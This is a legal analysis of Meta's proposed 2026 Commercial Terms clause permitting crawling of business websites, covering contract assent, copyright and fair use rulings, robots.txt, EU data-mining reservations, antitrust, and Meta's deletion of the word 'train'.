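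Meta's own description of the merger makes the claim harder to defend. In the announcement that Beale quotes, Meta said it wanted to "reduce overlap between our agreements" by merging the Product Catalog Terms into the Commercial Terms, and the generative AI terms into the Self-Serve Ad Terms. Beale noticed that the Product Catalog Terms do not mention crawling. The generative AI terms did, so consolidation could explain a crawling clause in the new ad terms, which according to Kubicki received the same wider permission. It does not explain why the clause also appeared in the Commercial Terms, which apply to businesses that never advertise.

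Meta could reply that it used "consolidate" loosely and wanted one rule for all its business customers. That would be a reasonable aim for a legal department, but a rule that once applied only to advertisers would still now apply to more people.

Meta later weakened its own argument when it explained its edit to the use sentence. According to *'We’ve Heard You': Meta Tweaks Controversial Website-Scraping Terms Slightly* (Pearl, 2026), Meta said the crawling terms it had consolidated "only applied to our ads and business products". The original use sentence had referred to Meta Company Products. On the more natural reading of that phrase, and by Meta's own account of the older terms, the first version allowed Meta to do more than the documents it was supposed to combine.

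## What the permission would change in law

Meta already crawls news sites without a contract that allows it, but copying a website carries legal risks, and a valid permission would remove most of them at once. The risks vary with what Meta copies, how its software reaches the page and which country's law applies. Heer saw the terms as a way to insulate Meta from fair use arguments, which have had mixed results in US courts. This protection was probably the biggest gain, though the crawling clause would also have changed Meta's position on logins, robots.txt and European copyright.

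All of this depends on whether a publisher that simply carries on using Facebook has agreed to anything.

### Does carrying on count as agreeing?

Meta planned to treat continued business use as agreement, without asking anyone to tick a box, as Heaton pointed out.

State law governs most contracts in the United States. When a company puts its terms online, courts generally look for notice that a reasonable person would see and an act that shows agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, required both unless the company could prove that the user actually knew the terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the same court refused to enforce terms that the bookseller had only linked to at the bottom of its web pages. Changes to an existing contract also require notice. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007),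 a phone company had posted new terms on its website without telling a customer, and the Ninth Circuit held that customers don't have to keep checking a website for changes to their contract.

Meta would do better than those companies because it published a preview and put a notice in its business dashboard, where Beale found it four weeks before the terms were due to take effect. A publisher could object that only its social media editor opens the dashboard. That objection might have worked if the clause had received less press coverage, but a newspaper that has run a story about it can hardly deny knowing about it.

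Some publishers tried to refuse the terms in writing while staying on Facebook. In its letter of 22 October, the News/Media Alliance gave notice that its members did not consent and reserved their rights if Meta went ahead. The letter makes it harder for Meta to argue that publishers accepted silently, but it also shows that their trade body knew the terms, which works against the members.

In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web services company, used software to collect customer details from Register.com's database every day. It saw Register.com's conditions each time but argued that it had never accepted them. The federal appeals court in New York held that Verio had accepted the conditions by taking the data while knowing about them, much as a shopper who takes an apple from a stall with a price sign owes the price. On that reasoning, a publisher that objects to Meta's terms and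 then posts a story to its Page has probably agreed to them.

A publisher could still argue that the clause is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. California courts ask whether one side had any real choice and whether the term itself is one-sided, and a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Publishers have decent arguments on both points. Meta offered the terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and, in Topic's view, buried the provision in them. A newspaper would give Meta access to its whole website and get only the Page it already had. But judges are less willing to accept this argument from companies than from consumers, especially from companies with lawyers. They can also limit a clause instead of striking it, so a court might let Meta read a newspaper's subscription shop but not its archive.

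Topic's advice, reported by Bot Mutiny, to assume that a court would enforce the clause therefore seems sound. A publisher that wrongly assumes the clause is void may have given away its archive, while one that wrongly assumes it is valid has wasted some effort on blocking crawlers or negotiating. Following the advice would cause a large loss only if the publisher left Facebook.

### Who can agree for a newspaper?

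The person who keeps using the Page may have no power to license the newspaper's articles. The law of agency, which decides when one person can bind another, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority comes from what the employer has told the employee to do. A social media editor whose job is to post stories almost certainly lacks actual authority to license the archive.

Apparent authority depends on what the employer has led outsiders to believe. If the fictional Harbour Gazette puts an editor in charge of its Page, Meta can reasonably assume that the editor may accept ordinary terms for running a Page. Meta could less reasonably assume that the same editor may license decades of journalism. It has negotiated paid AI licences with CNN, Le Monde Group and others, so it knows that publishers do not normally leave these decisions to the staff who run their Facebook Pages.

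Meta has dealt with this problem more directly in its terms for the Llama API, a service for software developers. In the version ConductAtlas archived, anyone acting for a company promises to have the authority to bind it. That promise is useful to Meta but does not settle whether the company is bound, because an employee cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

The argument about the editor would also weaken with time. If the Gazette's management learns of the terms and keeps the Page running, a court could find that it ratified the agreement, meaning that it approved afterwards what an employee had done without authority. After two weeks of headlines in October 2026, few news executives could say they hadn't heard of the terms.

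### Work the publisher does not own

Even a publisher that is clearly bound by the terms can license only what it controls. In the United States, a newspaper normally owns what its employees write for their jobs, but a freelance writer or photographer keeps the copyright unless a contract provides otherwise. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that publishers with the right to print freelancers' articles had infringed copyright by supplying those articles to electronic databases without the freelancers' permission.

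A newspaper licensed to publish an agency report or syndicated column usually cannot sublicense it unless its contract allows that. If Meta relied on the crawling clause to copy a piece the newspaper could not sublicense, it would not have the copyright owner's permission. An honest belief that it had permission would not be a defence, because copyright infringement does not require intent.

The planned terms would have passed much of that risk to the publisher. The News/Media Alliance pointed to Section 6a, under which publishers would indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, against claims by third parties over Meta's use of the content. The alliance also objected that publishers would have to make an "impossible warranty", or guarantee, about the content on their sites.

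Suppose Meta's crawler copies 200 photographs by a freelancer from the Gazette's website. The freelancer registered them in time to claim statutory damages, which US law sets within fixed limits without requiring proof of loss. The usual minimum is $750 for each work, so a court that found infringement would award at least $150,000 against Meta, and Meta could seek reimbursement from the Gazette. The Gazette, a weekly newspaper, would then be paying for copying by a company worth far more, which had paid nothing for the pictures. A court might refuse to enforce this too, but the Gazette would have to pay for the litigation to get that ruling.

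The indemnity therefore makes the permission worse for publishers than a free licence alone. A cautious lawyer would want to remove all outside content before giving Meta access, which is impractical on most news sites.

### Public pages and logins

Meta hardly needs permission to visit pages that anyone can open. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public profiles probably does not break that law, because a public page requires no authorisation.

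Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram, and lost. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public data while logged out. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* notes that Meta had for years relied on those terms in legal threats and lawsuits against scrapers. The law firm expected the ruling to make collecting public social media data significantly less risky. The same reasoning would help Meta when its own crawlers visit public news pages.

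Pages behind a login are different because readers must accept the site's conditions to see them, and news sites commonly forbid automated copying and false registrations in those conditions. Later in 2022, the trial court in the LinkedIn case found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake profiles. Without the clause, a publisher could make a similar claim if Meta created test credentials, and might add one under the hacking law.

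With the clause, Meta could answer that the publisher had authorised the accounts. It would not need to win on fair use, because these claims concern how the software gained access, not what Meta copied. This is the clearest change the clause would make in American law, since a contract would now permit conduct that had looked like trespass. Meta's answer would be weaker if the Gazette's own registration page still forbade automated accounts, because a judge would have to decide which of the two contracts prevailed.

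### A licence instead of a fair use defence

Copyright gives the owner of an article the exclusive right to copy it, so if Meta stores a copy without permission, it has to rely on fair use. Under US law, Meta would have to prove that defence, and it cannot be sure in advance how a judge will weigh the four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it Meta copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

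A valid licence makes that exercise unnecessary, because a publisher that has permitted a use cannot sue for infringement over it. US copyright law requires a signed document for an exclusive licence but not for a non-exclusive one, which is what the crawling clause would have given Meta. The dispute would then be about whether the licence covered what Meta did, and the answer could depend on whether the sentence on use included the verb "train".

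Three rulings explain why Meta might prefer a licence to a lawsuit:

| Case | What the company copied | What the court decided | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Books, both purchased and pirated, some of which it used to train its Claude models | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not | A $1.5 billion settlement |
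| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Pirated books, to train its Llama models | Meta's training was fair use on the evidence the authors had offered | A separate claim about sharing books while downloading them remained after the ruling |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, February 2025 | Summaries of legal points, to train a legal search tool | Not fair use | The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026 |

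Anthropic won the part of *Bartz* that matters most to Meta. Judge William Alsup considered training highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a new purpose instead of replacing them. But *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received approval in July 2026, and that its size shows how costly the copying surrounding training can be even when the training is lawful. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning in that case.

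Meta won *Kadrey* on narrow grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria stressed that he was ruling on the claims of 13 authors who had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can produce enough competing text to damage the market for the originals, but he found that these authors had not offered meaningful evidence of such damage. Other plaintiffs could present that evidence, and Meta still faces copyright suits.

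*Ross* is the first US appeals court decision on AI training and fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that includes headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Ross built a competing tool. As TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains, lawyers could type in a question and receive relevant passages from court opinions. Ross got its training data from memos that used Westlaw's headnotes, according to the questions on appeal reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ross argued that this use was internal and that its search engine never showed users any infringing text.

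The judges were not persuaded, and they called the dispute ordinary, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. A company had used a rival's protected work to build a competing product. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The Authors Alliance, which supports wider access to knowledge, objected that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

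Neither *Ross* nor *Kadrey* settles how a news publisher's case would turn out. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability* notes that Ross's system was not generative AI. Meta AI, by contrast, writes its own answers. The *Ross* decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California, where Meta has its headquarters. The facts of a particular product may matter more than either difference. A Meta AI answer built on a Gazette article would compete with that article, much as Ross competed with Westlaw. If Meta used the same article to help a model choose advertisements, it is much harder to see how the Gazette would lose readers.

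The judges disagree most sharply about licence fees. Publishers say that training on their work without payment deprives them of money they could earn by selling permission. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count that loss, partly because the argument is circular. A publisher is owed a fee only if the use requires permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who wrote the original *Ross* decision, did count the potential market for training data. Mills reports that the Third Circuit held that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

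That reading is probably too broad as a general rule for all AI training, because the case was between direct competitors. But it is uncomfortable for Meta, whose own deals helped create a licensing market for news. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* predicted that a ruling for Thomson Reuters would strengthen copyright holders' suits against Meta and other AI companies, and speed up licensing.

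The ruling probably did not prompt the crawling clause, because Beale saw the notice of the new terms three days after the decision, and Meta must have been drafting them for longer than that. But the decision made the clause more valuable. A broad, free permission might also have changed the evidence about the licensing market. Meta could have told a court that thousands of publishers had agreed to a price of zero, and publishers would have replied that they had agreed only because they needed Facebook.

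The three experts cautioned that the legality of training might still depend on fair use. That caution would apply even if a court enforced the clause, because Meta would still need the defence for any freelance photograph or wire story that the publisher had no right to license. The permission would have reduced the number of works for which Meta needed fair use.

### Does asking for permission concede that Meta needs it?

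Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, a trade body for book and journal publishers, argued that by including the clause, Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works in developing its products. The remark appears in an Associated Press story that the Free Speech Center republished as *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Pallante added that Meta was abusing its market power by forcing users to consent.

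The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", been refused, and released the parody anyway. The song's publisher argued that the request should count against the group. The court disagreed, because the group might have asked in good faith to avoid a lawsuit, and fair use needs no permission.

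Meta could make the same reply. It could add that the clause covers more than copyright, since a company needs authority to create accounts on someone else's website even if it has the right to use the text there. Pallante's argument about an admission is therefore legally weak.

Meta's payments to some publishers show that permission can be bought, though not that Meta believed training required it. A publisher could make a better argument by citing the payments as evidence of market harm before a judge willing to count lost licence fees.

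### The legal force of robots.txt

A robots.txt rule is technically a request, and one American court has so far treated it as little more than that. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming among other things that the company had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by bypassing the robots.txt files on its sites. The DMCA forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control who can walk on a lawn.

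That ruling did not make it lawful to copy the articles, and Ziff Davis could still sue over the copying. Publishers have also continued to bring DMCA claims against AI companies. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026. A paywall or a server that refuses a crawler is a more promising basis for such a claim than a text file, because it keeps visitors out.

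A robots.txt rule can also be evidence of what the owner permitted. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for keeping cached copies of his web pages. He knew that a simple instruction in the pages' code would have stopped Google from offering the copies, but chose not to use it. A federal court in Nevada found that he had given Google an implied licence. A publisher that tells a crawler to stay away has made its refusal clear, which undermines any claim of implied permission and may help to show that later infringement was wilful. Statutory damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

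News organisations feared that the crawling clause would override that refusal, because the same publisher would also have expressly permitted crawling. Meta could argue that a court should begin with the contract, in which the publisher authorised crawling without reserving any right to block it.

Suppose the Gazette accepts the terms in November, then blocks Meta's training crawler in December, hoping to cancel the permission. US courts generally allow an owner to withdraw a non-exclusive licence granted for nothing in return. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008) that a non-exclusive licence is irrevocable if the owner received something in exchange. Meta would argue that the Gazette received the use of its business products. The terms let businesses opt out by no longer using those products, but did not offer robots.txt as a way to opt out.

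The Gazette would have a reasonable reply, because the crawling clause did not oblige websites to admit Meta's software. A publisher could block it without breaking the contract. The Gazette could also argue that permission to crawl should be read alongside the ordinary signals that crawlers use, particularly if Meta's public statements supported that reading. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. Even if Meta had permission to ignore the file, the Gazette could have kept its software out with technical barriers.

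Even then, publishers would have had difficulty blocking Meta's crawlers selectively. The News/Media Alliance pointed out that publishers generally have to admit Meta's advertising crawler, Meta-ExternalAds, for their ads to work, and that the terms did not restrict what Meta could do with the pages it collected. A publisher that blocked Meta-ExternalAgent but admitted Meta-ExternalAds might therefore have found that the original sentence on use still permitted training on its articles.

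### The European right to reserve content

In the European Union, an instruction to crawlers can have much more legal force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to look for patterns in large amounts of material. Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, including commercially, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For content on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an appropriate way to reserve it. Robots.txt is the obvious candidate, although Europeans still dispute which signals are clear enough.

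So a European publisher does not have to argue the four fair use factors before a judge. A developer needs a licence if the exception does not cover its use, or if the exception covers it but the publisher has made an effective reservation. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

The clause would have bypassed this system, because a reservation limits what others may do without permission but does not cancel a permission the publisher has given. Suppose a newspaper in Lyon has blocked Meta's training crawler since 2024. Before the new terms, the block would be good evidence that Meta could not use the mining exception. Afterwards, Meta would no longer need the exception, because it could point to a contract. In Europe, the clause could therefore have deprived such blocks of their legal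 force against Meta. Mean CEO, which raised the European copyright issue for startup founders, put the share of leading websites that block Meta-ExternalAgent at 19%.

European publishers, however, would have had more ways to resist the contract. German courts can disregard surprising terms in a standard contract and review unfair ones even when both parties are businesses. The 2019 directive also gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their publications by companies such as Meta, and a judge might hesitate to find that a newspaper had surrendered it by running a Facebook Page. But the publisher would have to raise these arguments against the permission, whereas under Article 4 its reservation of rights was already enough to exclude its work from the text and data mining exception.

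### Tying and market power

Publishers could also challenge the condition itself, which Sobel compared to tying. The usual example of tying is a printer manufacturer that sells its printers only to customers who agree to buy its ink.

To win a tying claim in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove four things:

- The case involves two separate products, such as the printer and the ink.
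- The seller makes customers take the second product in order to get the first.
- The seller has enough power in the market for the first product to force that choice on them.
- The arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product.

Courts sometimes also require proof that the arrangement harmed competition overall, as a federal appeals court did for software platforms in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001).

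The second requirement looks easy to meet, since Meta offered no opt-out from crawling. The first is harder to meet because a customer buys ink from the manufacturer, whereas a newspaper would have been supplying content to Meta for free. A closer match is coercive reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company will sell to a customer only if the customer also supplies it with something. In *Betaseed v. U and I* (1982), the Ninth Circuit treated such arrangements much like tying. Sobel offered a comparison rather than a complete legal claim, and it captures the publishers' complaint well even though the roles of buyer and seller are partly reversed.

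Market power would be the most expensive part to prove. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the US government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking, because Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. That case concerned ordinary users, and a publisher could try to define a narrower market for reaching readers through Pages or targeted ads. It would then need evidence of how many readers it would lose by leaving and how few it could recover elsewhere. It would also have to show that the condition affected the market for news licences. Meta's earlier payments to publishers would again be useful evidence for this.

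European competition law suits the complaint better. It prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions, so a publisher need not argue that Meta tied one product to another, as a company might tie ink to printers. It also specifically lists as an abuse making a contract depend on obligations unconnected with its subject. Permission to copy a newspaper's archive has little connection with running a Facebook Page. British and Norwegian publishers found authorities willing to examine the terms on this kind of basis before Meta shelved them. A publisher still has to prove that Meta is dominant, but it can challenge an exploitative condition without showing that the clause drove any of Meta's competitors out of business.

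## The removal of the word "train"

Meta changed the planned terms before any court had ruled on them. On 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab's report, the company deleted "train" from the sentence on how it could use scraped content and limited those uses to "advertising and business products". It did not change the clause on crawling. Some outlets nevertheless reported that Meta had removed the whole provision, and accounts differ on the date of the change.

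### From the report to the edit

Nieman Lab published its report on Thursday 15 October, a day after Beale published the clause. Meta had not answered Beale's emails about the clause, but it responded publicly within a day of the report.

In a statement time-stamped 11:55 on Friday 16 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) called the new terms "outrageous and probably illegal". It was judging the original text, which Meta had not yet edited. The qualifier "probably" was justified. Six days later, Rijo (2026) noted in *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms* that no court or regulator had found the terms anticompetitive.

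Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, replied to the reports on X the same day. According to Rijo, Stone said it was "false" that the updated terms would allow Meta to scrape news sites. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Verge's report, Stone and another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, also said that Meta was not changing how it used web crawlers and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false".

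The second denial is easier to defend than the first. Meta may well have had no plans to change how it crawls, but the terms did allow it to scrape news sites, at least those of publishers with business accounts.

Rijo's article on the terms, published just after 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, still quoted the sentence containing "train". Meta published its revision that afternoon, according to Deck and Tameez's follow-up, quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). Roberts then gave The Verge a new statement that began "We've heard you".

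The terms were a preview, so no business had yet accepted the original wording. Meta could replace the sentence without releasing anyone from it.

### Friday or Saturday?

Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, dates the edit to Saturday 17 October. Nieman Lab dates it to Friday, both in the follow-up that Heer quotes and in Tameez's account of 5 November, which gives the date as 16 October.

Friday is the more likely date. Deck and Tameez were following the document closely enough to give a time of day, while Bot Mutiny says it read only the part of The Verge's article outside the paywall. Saturday may be when The Verge reported the change. Time zones could also have contributed to the discrepancy, since late Friday afternoon at Meta's headquarters in California is already Saturday in London.

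If the Friday date is correct, Meta called the reports false and rewrote the sentence on the same day. The timing looks bad for Stone but does not prove he was dishonest, because a company that thinks people have misread its contract has a good reason to reword it quickly.

### The wording before and after

Meta put the edited text at the same web address as the original and took the page down on 5 November, so a complete copy of the edited sentence is hard to find. Nieman Lab described the two main changes, and the News/Media Alliance quoted part of the new wording in its 22 October letter. The left-hand column below comes from the UK edition that Rijo reproduced.

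| | Before the edit | After the edit, as the alliance quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta may do with the content | "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" | "develop, improve, research, and maintain" |
| For which products | "the Meta Company Products, services and features provided under these Commercial Terms" | "advertising and business products" |

"Develop", "improve", "research" and "maintain" therefore stayed. "Provide" may be gone too, since the alliance's quotation starts at "develop". That would help publishers, because "provide" was the best basis in the text for showing users passages of publishers' articles. But the alliance may have started its quotation one word late, and Nieman Lab mentioned only the loss of "train".

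The other small difference favours Meta, because to "maintain the integrity of" a product most naturally means keeping out scams and fake accounts, whereas to "maintain" a product can mean almost any work that keeps it running. The shorter phrase is probably Meta's own, because the alliance used an ellipsis elsewhere in the letter when it skipped words. Still, the alliance introduced the quotation by saying that Meta "now says" it will use the content this way, which could refer to a statement by the company. Nieman Lab independently confirms that the use is limited to advertising and business products, but the exact list of verbs comes only from the letter.

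In the same letter, the alliance also wrote that the terms let Meta use publishers' content to "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products", which is easy to misread as meaning that the new limit does not exist. Those words almost exactly match a different sentence in Section 1, about content that businesses post on Meta's own platforms, and that sentence had lacked "train" from the start.

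The alliance was probably quoting two separate permissions. If the Harbour Gazette posted a photograph on its Facebook Page, Meta could use it for any of its products, but the edited sentence allowed Meta to use an article its crawler took from the Gazette's website only for advertising and business products. This arrangement is more sensible than the original, in which Meta claimed the right to train on articles it had fetched itself but did not expressly claim that right over material the newspaper had chosen to post.

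### A word or a whole sentence?

Bot Mutiny, again citing The Verge, reported that Meta had removed the entire use sentence. TechCrunch, also relying on The Verge, wrote that "the provision has been removed". The Jordanian news site Ammon News republished the TechCrunch story as *Meta removes language that raised scraping and AI training concerns* (2026). *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) instead described a change of wording, as Nieman Lab did.

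The accounts are compatible if Meta replaced the old sentence with a narrower one, since someone looking for the original on Saturday would not have found it. But Nieman Lab described a list that had lost one verb, and the alliance quoted what remained, which shows that Meta still claimed a right to use the content. Saying that Meta removed a word understates the edit, because Meta also changed the products, but saying that it removed the provision is worse, because a publisher could think the permission to scrape was gone.

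The edit left the permission to crawl in place. Bot Mutiny pointed out on 18 October that the coverage it had reviewed did not settle this, and *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl* (Southern, 2026) confirmed it the next day. On 22 October, the News/Media Alliance quoted the crawling clause, including its references to scrapers, test credentials and periodic updates, as Rijo had reported it before the edit. *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (AAP, 2026), a press release from the Association of American Publishers, still quoted most of the clause on 28 October.

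For a few days, publishers could read conflicting accounts of the terms. On Sunday 18 October, Kubicki was still reporting that Meta could use business websites to train its products. On Monday, Ammon News reported that the provision no longer existed. Both reports were wrong about the text Meta was displaying at the time.

### Meta's explanation

Meta said the clause was meant to get accurate product information for ads and recommendations. On the day of the edit, Rijo summarised the company as saying that the change was only about reading product details from shopping sites.

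Meta has a real need to recheck advertisers' websites. If a shop advertises boots on Instagram for $120 and then cuts the price to $90 on its own website, the ad will keep showing the old price until Meta's software checks the page again, which may put buyers off. Outdated information can also lead Meta to recommend boots that have sold out.

Parts of the planned terms fit this account well. Software that checks prices has to revisit a site regularly, which would explain why Meta wanted to "periodically pull updates". Meta was also merging its Product Catalog Terms into the Commercial Terms, so it had a reason to put a paragraph about product data there, even though the older catalogue terms did not mention crawling.

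In the statement to The Verge, Roberts said that the crawling terms Meta had consolidated covered only its ads and business products, and that Meta had now "clarified that in the terms themselves". On this account, Meta had always meant the narrower version, and the experts had found a drafting problem.

### Clarification or concession?

Meta's account is believable when it comes to the range of products. The sentence about posted content also refers to "Meta Company Products, services and features", so a drafter could have reused a standard phrase without considering how broad it would be when applied to other people's websites. The end of the original sentence gave Meta some basis for a narrow reading, though a broad reading was more natural.

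The deletion of "train" is harder to explain as a clarification. If Meta had only wanted to limit the clause to advertising, it could have changed which products the clause covers and kept "train". The word would still have been useful there, because companies train the models that choose which ads to show.

Meta therefore either gave up a permission that its advertising business could have used, or decided that "develop" and "improve" were enough without "train". The first would be a real concession to publishers. In the second case, Meta would have lost very little by removing the word that caused the outcry. Roberts's statement does not show which happened, because it did not mention training.

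The contracts that Meta said it was consolidating also make "clarified" an odd description. As Southern noted, one of them, the Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025, already allowed training. When Meta removed "train" from the planned Commercial Terms, it made them narrower on this point than the older ad terms. The change did more for publishers than restate an existing rule, and Meta could have claimed credit for it.

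But a publisher that bought ads would also have needed to check whether Meta had removed "train" from the Self-Serve Ad Terms. Southern describes the edit as a change to the Commercial Terms, and Kubicki had found the same wider crawling permission in the planned version of the ad terms.

Even so, the edit would have weakened Meta's position in a dispute. If Meta had trained the model behind its consumer assistant, Meta AI, on the Gazette's archive and the Gazette had sued, Meta's lawyers could have pointed to "train" in the original sentence and to a definition of Meta's products that includes AI. After the edit, they would have had to persuade a judge that "develop" or "improve" includes training and that a consumer chatbot is an advertising or business product. Legal experts told Nieman Lab that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping, but the Gazette would have had a much stronger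 case against this particular use than before.

The edit also did little to bring the contract into line with Meta's stated purpose of reading product details on shopping sites. It changed only what Meta could do with pages after visiting them. The crawling clause still covered "any content available through" a business's sites and still let Meta create logins. Meta could have limited the clause to product listings or to pages that advertisers submitted, as its generative AI ad terms did. Under either limit, it could still have found the new price of the boots.

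### What "no change" meant

Meta's wording about robots.txt changed slightly between the first email to Nieman Lab and the statement to The Verge. In the email, a spokesperson said content owners could use the file to "manage how their content is accessed". After the edit, Roberts said they could use it "to signal their preferences".

The second version is more accurate, since robots.txt is a request, but it is a weaker assurance because a company can ignore the preference an owner signals. Nobody has shown that Meta changed the wording on purpose, and spokespeople don't always choose words for their legal effect. But Meta was asking publishers to trust these statements over a contract that did not mention robots.txt. Heer sarcastically advised giving Meta's word on X as much weight as the public's trust in the company deserved.

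Meta's promise not to change how it used crawlers was also less reassuring than it sounded, because its developer documentation lists training foundation AI models as one purpose of Meta-ExternalAgent. If nothing changed, that crawler would go on collecting pages for training wherever site owners had not blocked it. Without the word "train" in its Commercial Terms, Meta would have to defend the training by relying on fair use, a paid licence or the ad contracts already in force.

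## Why experts said the edited clause was still broad

In a follow-up on 17 October, the day after the edit, Deck and Tameez reported that legal experts had warned that the terms "still grant broad scraping permissions, despite language changes". The quotation is from the headline, as listed in Tameez's November article. The experts also thought the terms could override robots.txt files, according to the passage Heer quotes.

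Grimmelmann was the bluntest, saying that permission to "develop" advertising and business products was "still broad enough to drive a truck through", as quoted by the News/Media Alliance. This means only that the new wording ruled out very little, which is a weaker claim than the one he made on 15 October, when he said the text clearly gave Meta permission to train AI.

Topic's objection that Meta had buried the provision and Sobel's comparison with tying did not depend on the word "train", so both still applied after the edit.

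Nieman Lab reported on the experts' views again on 26 October, after Meta moved the start date to 20 November. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises that report in *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback*, a post that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. Topic and Grimmelmann were still sceptical, and Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer and professor, raised separate concerns under European law.

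### The permission to copy did not change

Ten days after the edit, *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* (Southern, 2026) reported that the permission to crawl had not changed. Meta could still have copied the Harbour Gazette's whole archive, created accounts to get past its registration page and come back for updates. The crawling clause is the broader half of the passage because it covers everyone with a business account and any content on their sites.

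A limit on use is also much harder to police than a limit on copying, because a publisher's server logs record only visits. If someone at Meta had added the copies to the wrong dataset, the Gazette would probably have learned of it only through a leak or a lawsuit.

Meta could also have changed the wording again after collecting the pages. The original sentence about use covered "any content from such domains", regardless of when Meta had collected it, and nobody reported that the edit changed this. Suppose Meta spent 2027 collecting pages for advertising and put "train" back in 2028. A publisher that kept using its Page after the second change would arguably have approved training on everything Meta had collected under the narrower wording. The terms did not rule this out, though nobody has shown that Meta planned it.

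The crawling clause lets Meta's software "analyse" the sites, and that verb alone might even permit training. The EU's copyright directive defines text and data mining as a form of automated analysis, which arguably includes training a language model. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would make the limits in the use sentence pointless.

### Whether "develop" includes training

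The alliance called the edit insufficient because Meta had not expressly prohibited training, according to *メタ、商用規約から「学習」の文言削除 パブリッシャー団体は「不十分」と反発* (久遠, 2026). The objection is fair because deleting a verb from a list of permitted uses removes the permission only if no other verb on the list covers the same act.

"Develop" may well cover training, because training is a large part of developing a language model. Companies also commonly improve a model by training it further. Meta could argue that the word "train" was redundant.

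Meta could also point to the neighbouring sentence about content that businesses post on its platforms. That list never included "train", yet Meta can already train AI on ordinary users' public posts, according to an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary users accept a different contract.

A publisher's lawyer would reply that Meta's deletion of "train" shows that the final terms don't permit training. When a company strikes a word from a draft, a court may take this as evidence that the final text excludes what the word described. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968), California's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider evidence outside a contract if the contract's words could reasonably have the meaning that one side proposes. Here, experts objected to "train", Meta removed it the next day, and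 its spokesperson began his statement with "We've heard you". A judge might find it hard to accept that Meta had heard an objection to training and kept the same permission under another verb.

The publisher could also cite Meta's other documents to argue that "improve" does not necessarily include training. Meta had already asked for permission to train models in its Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025. Its developer documentation lists training foundation models and improving products as separate uses of Meta-ExternalAgent. If "improve" always included training, Meta would not have needed to list both.

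Still, the deletion is weaker evidence than it would be in a negotiated contract, where both companies know what they have agreed when one strikes out a word at the other's request. Meta rewrote its own preview without negotiating and called the change a clarification. Its lawyers could say that it removed a word that alarmed people but never promised to stop doing anything.

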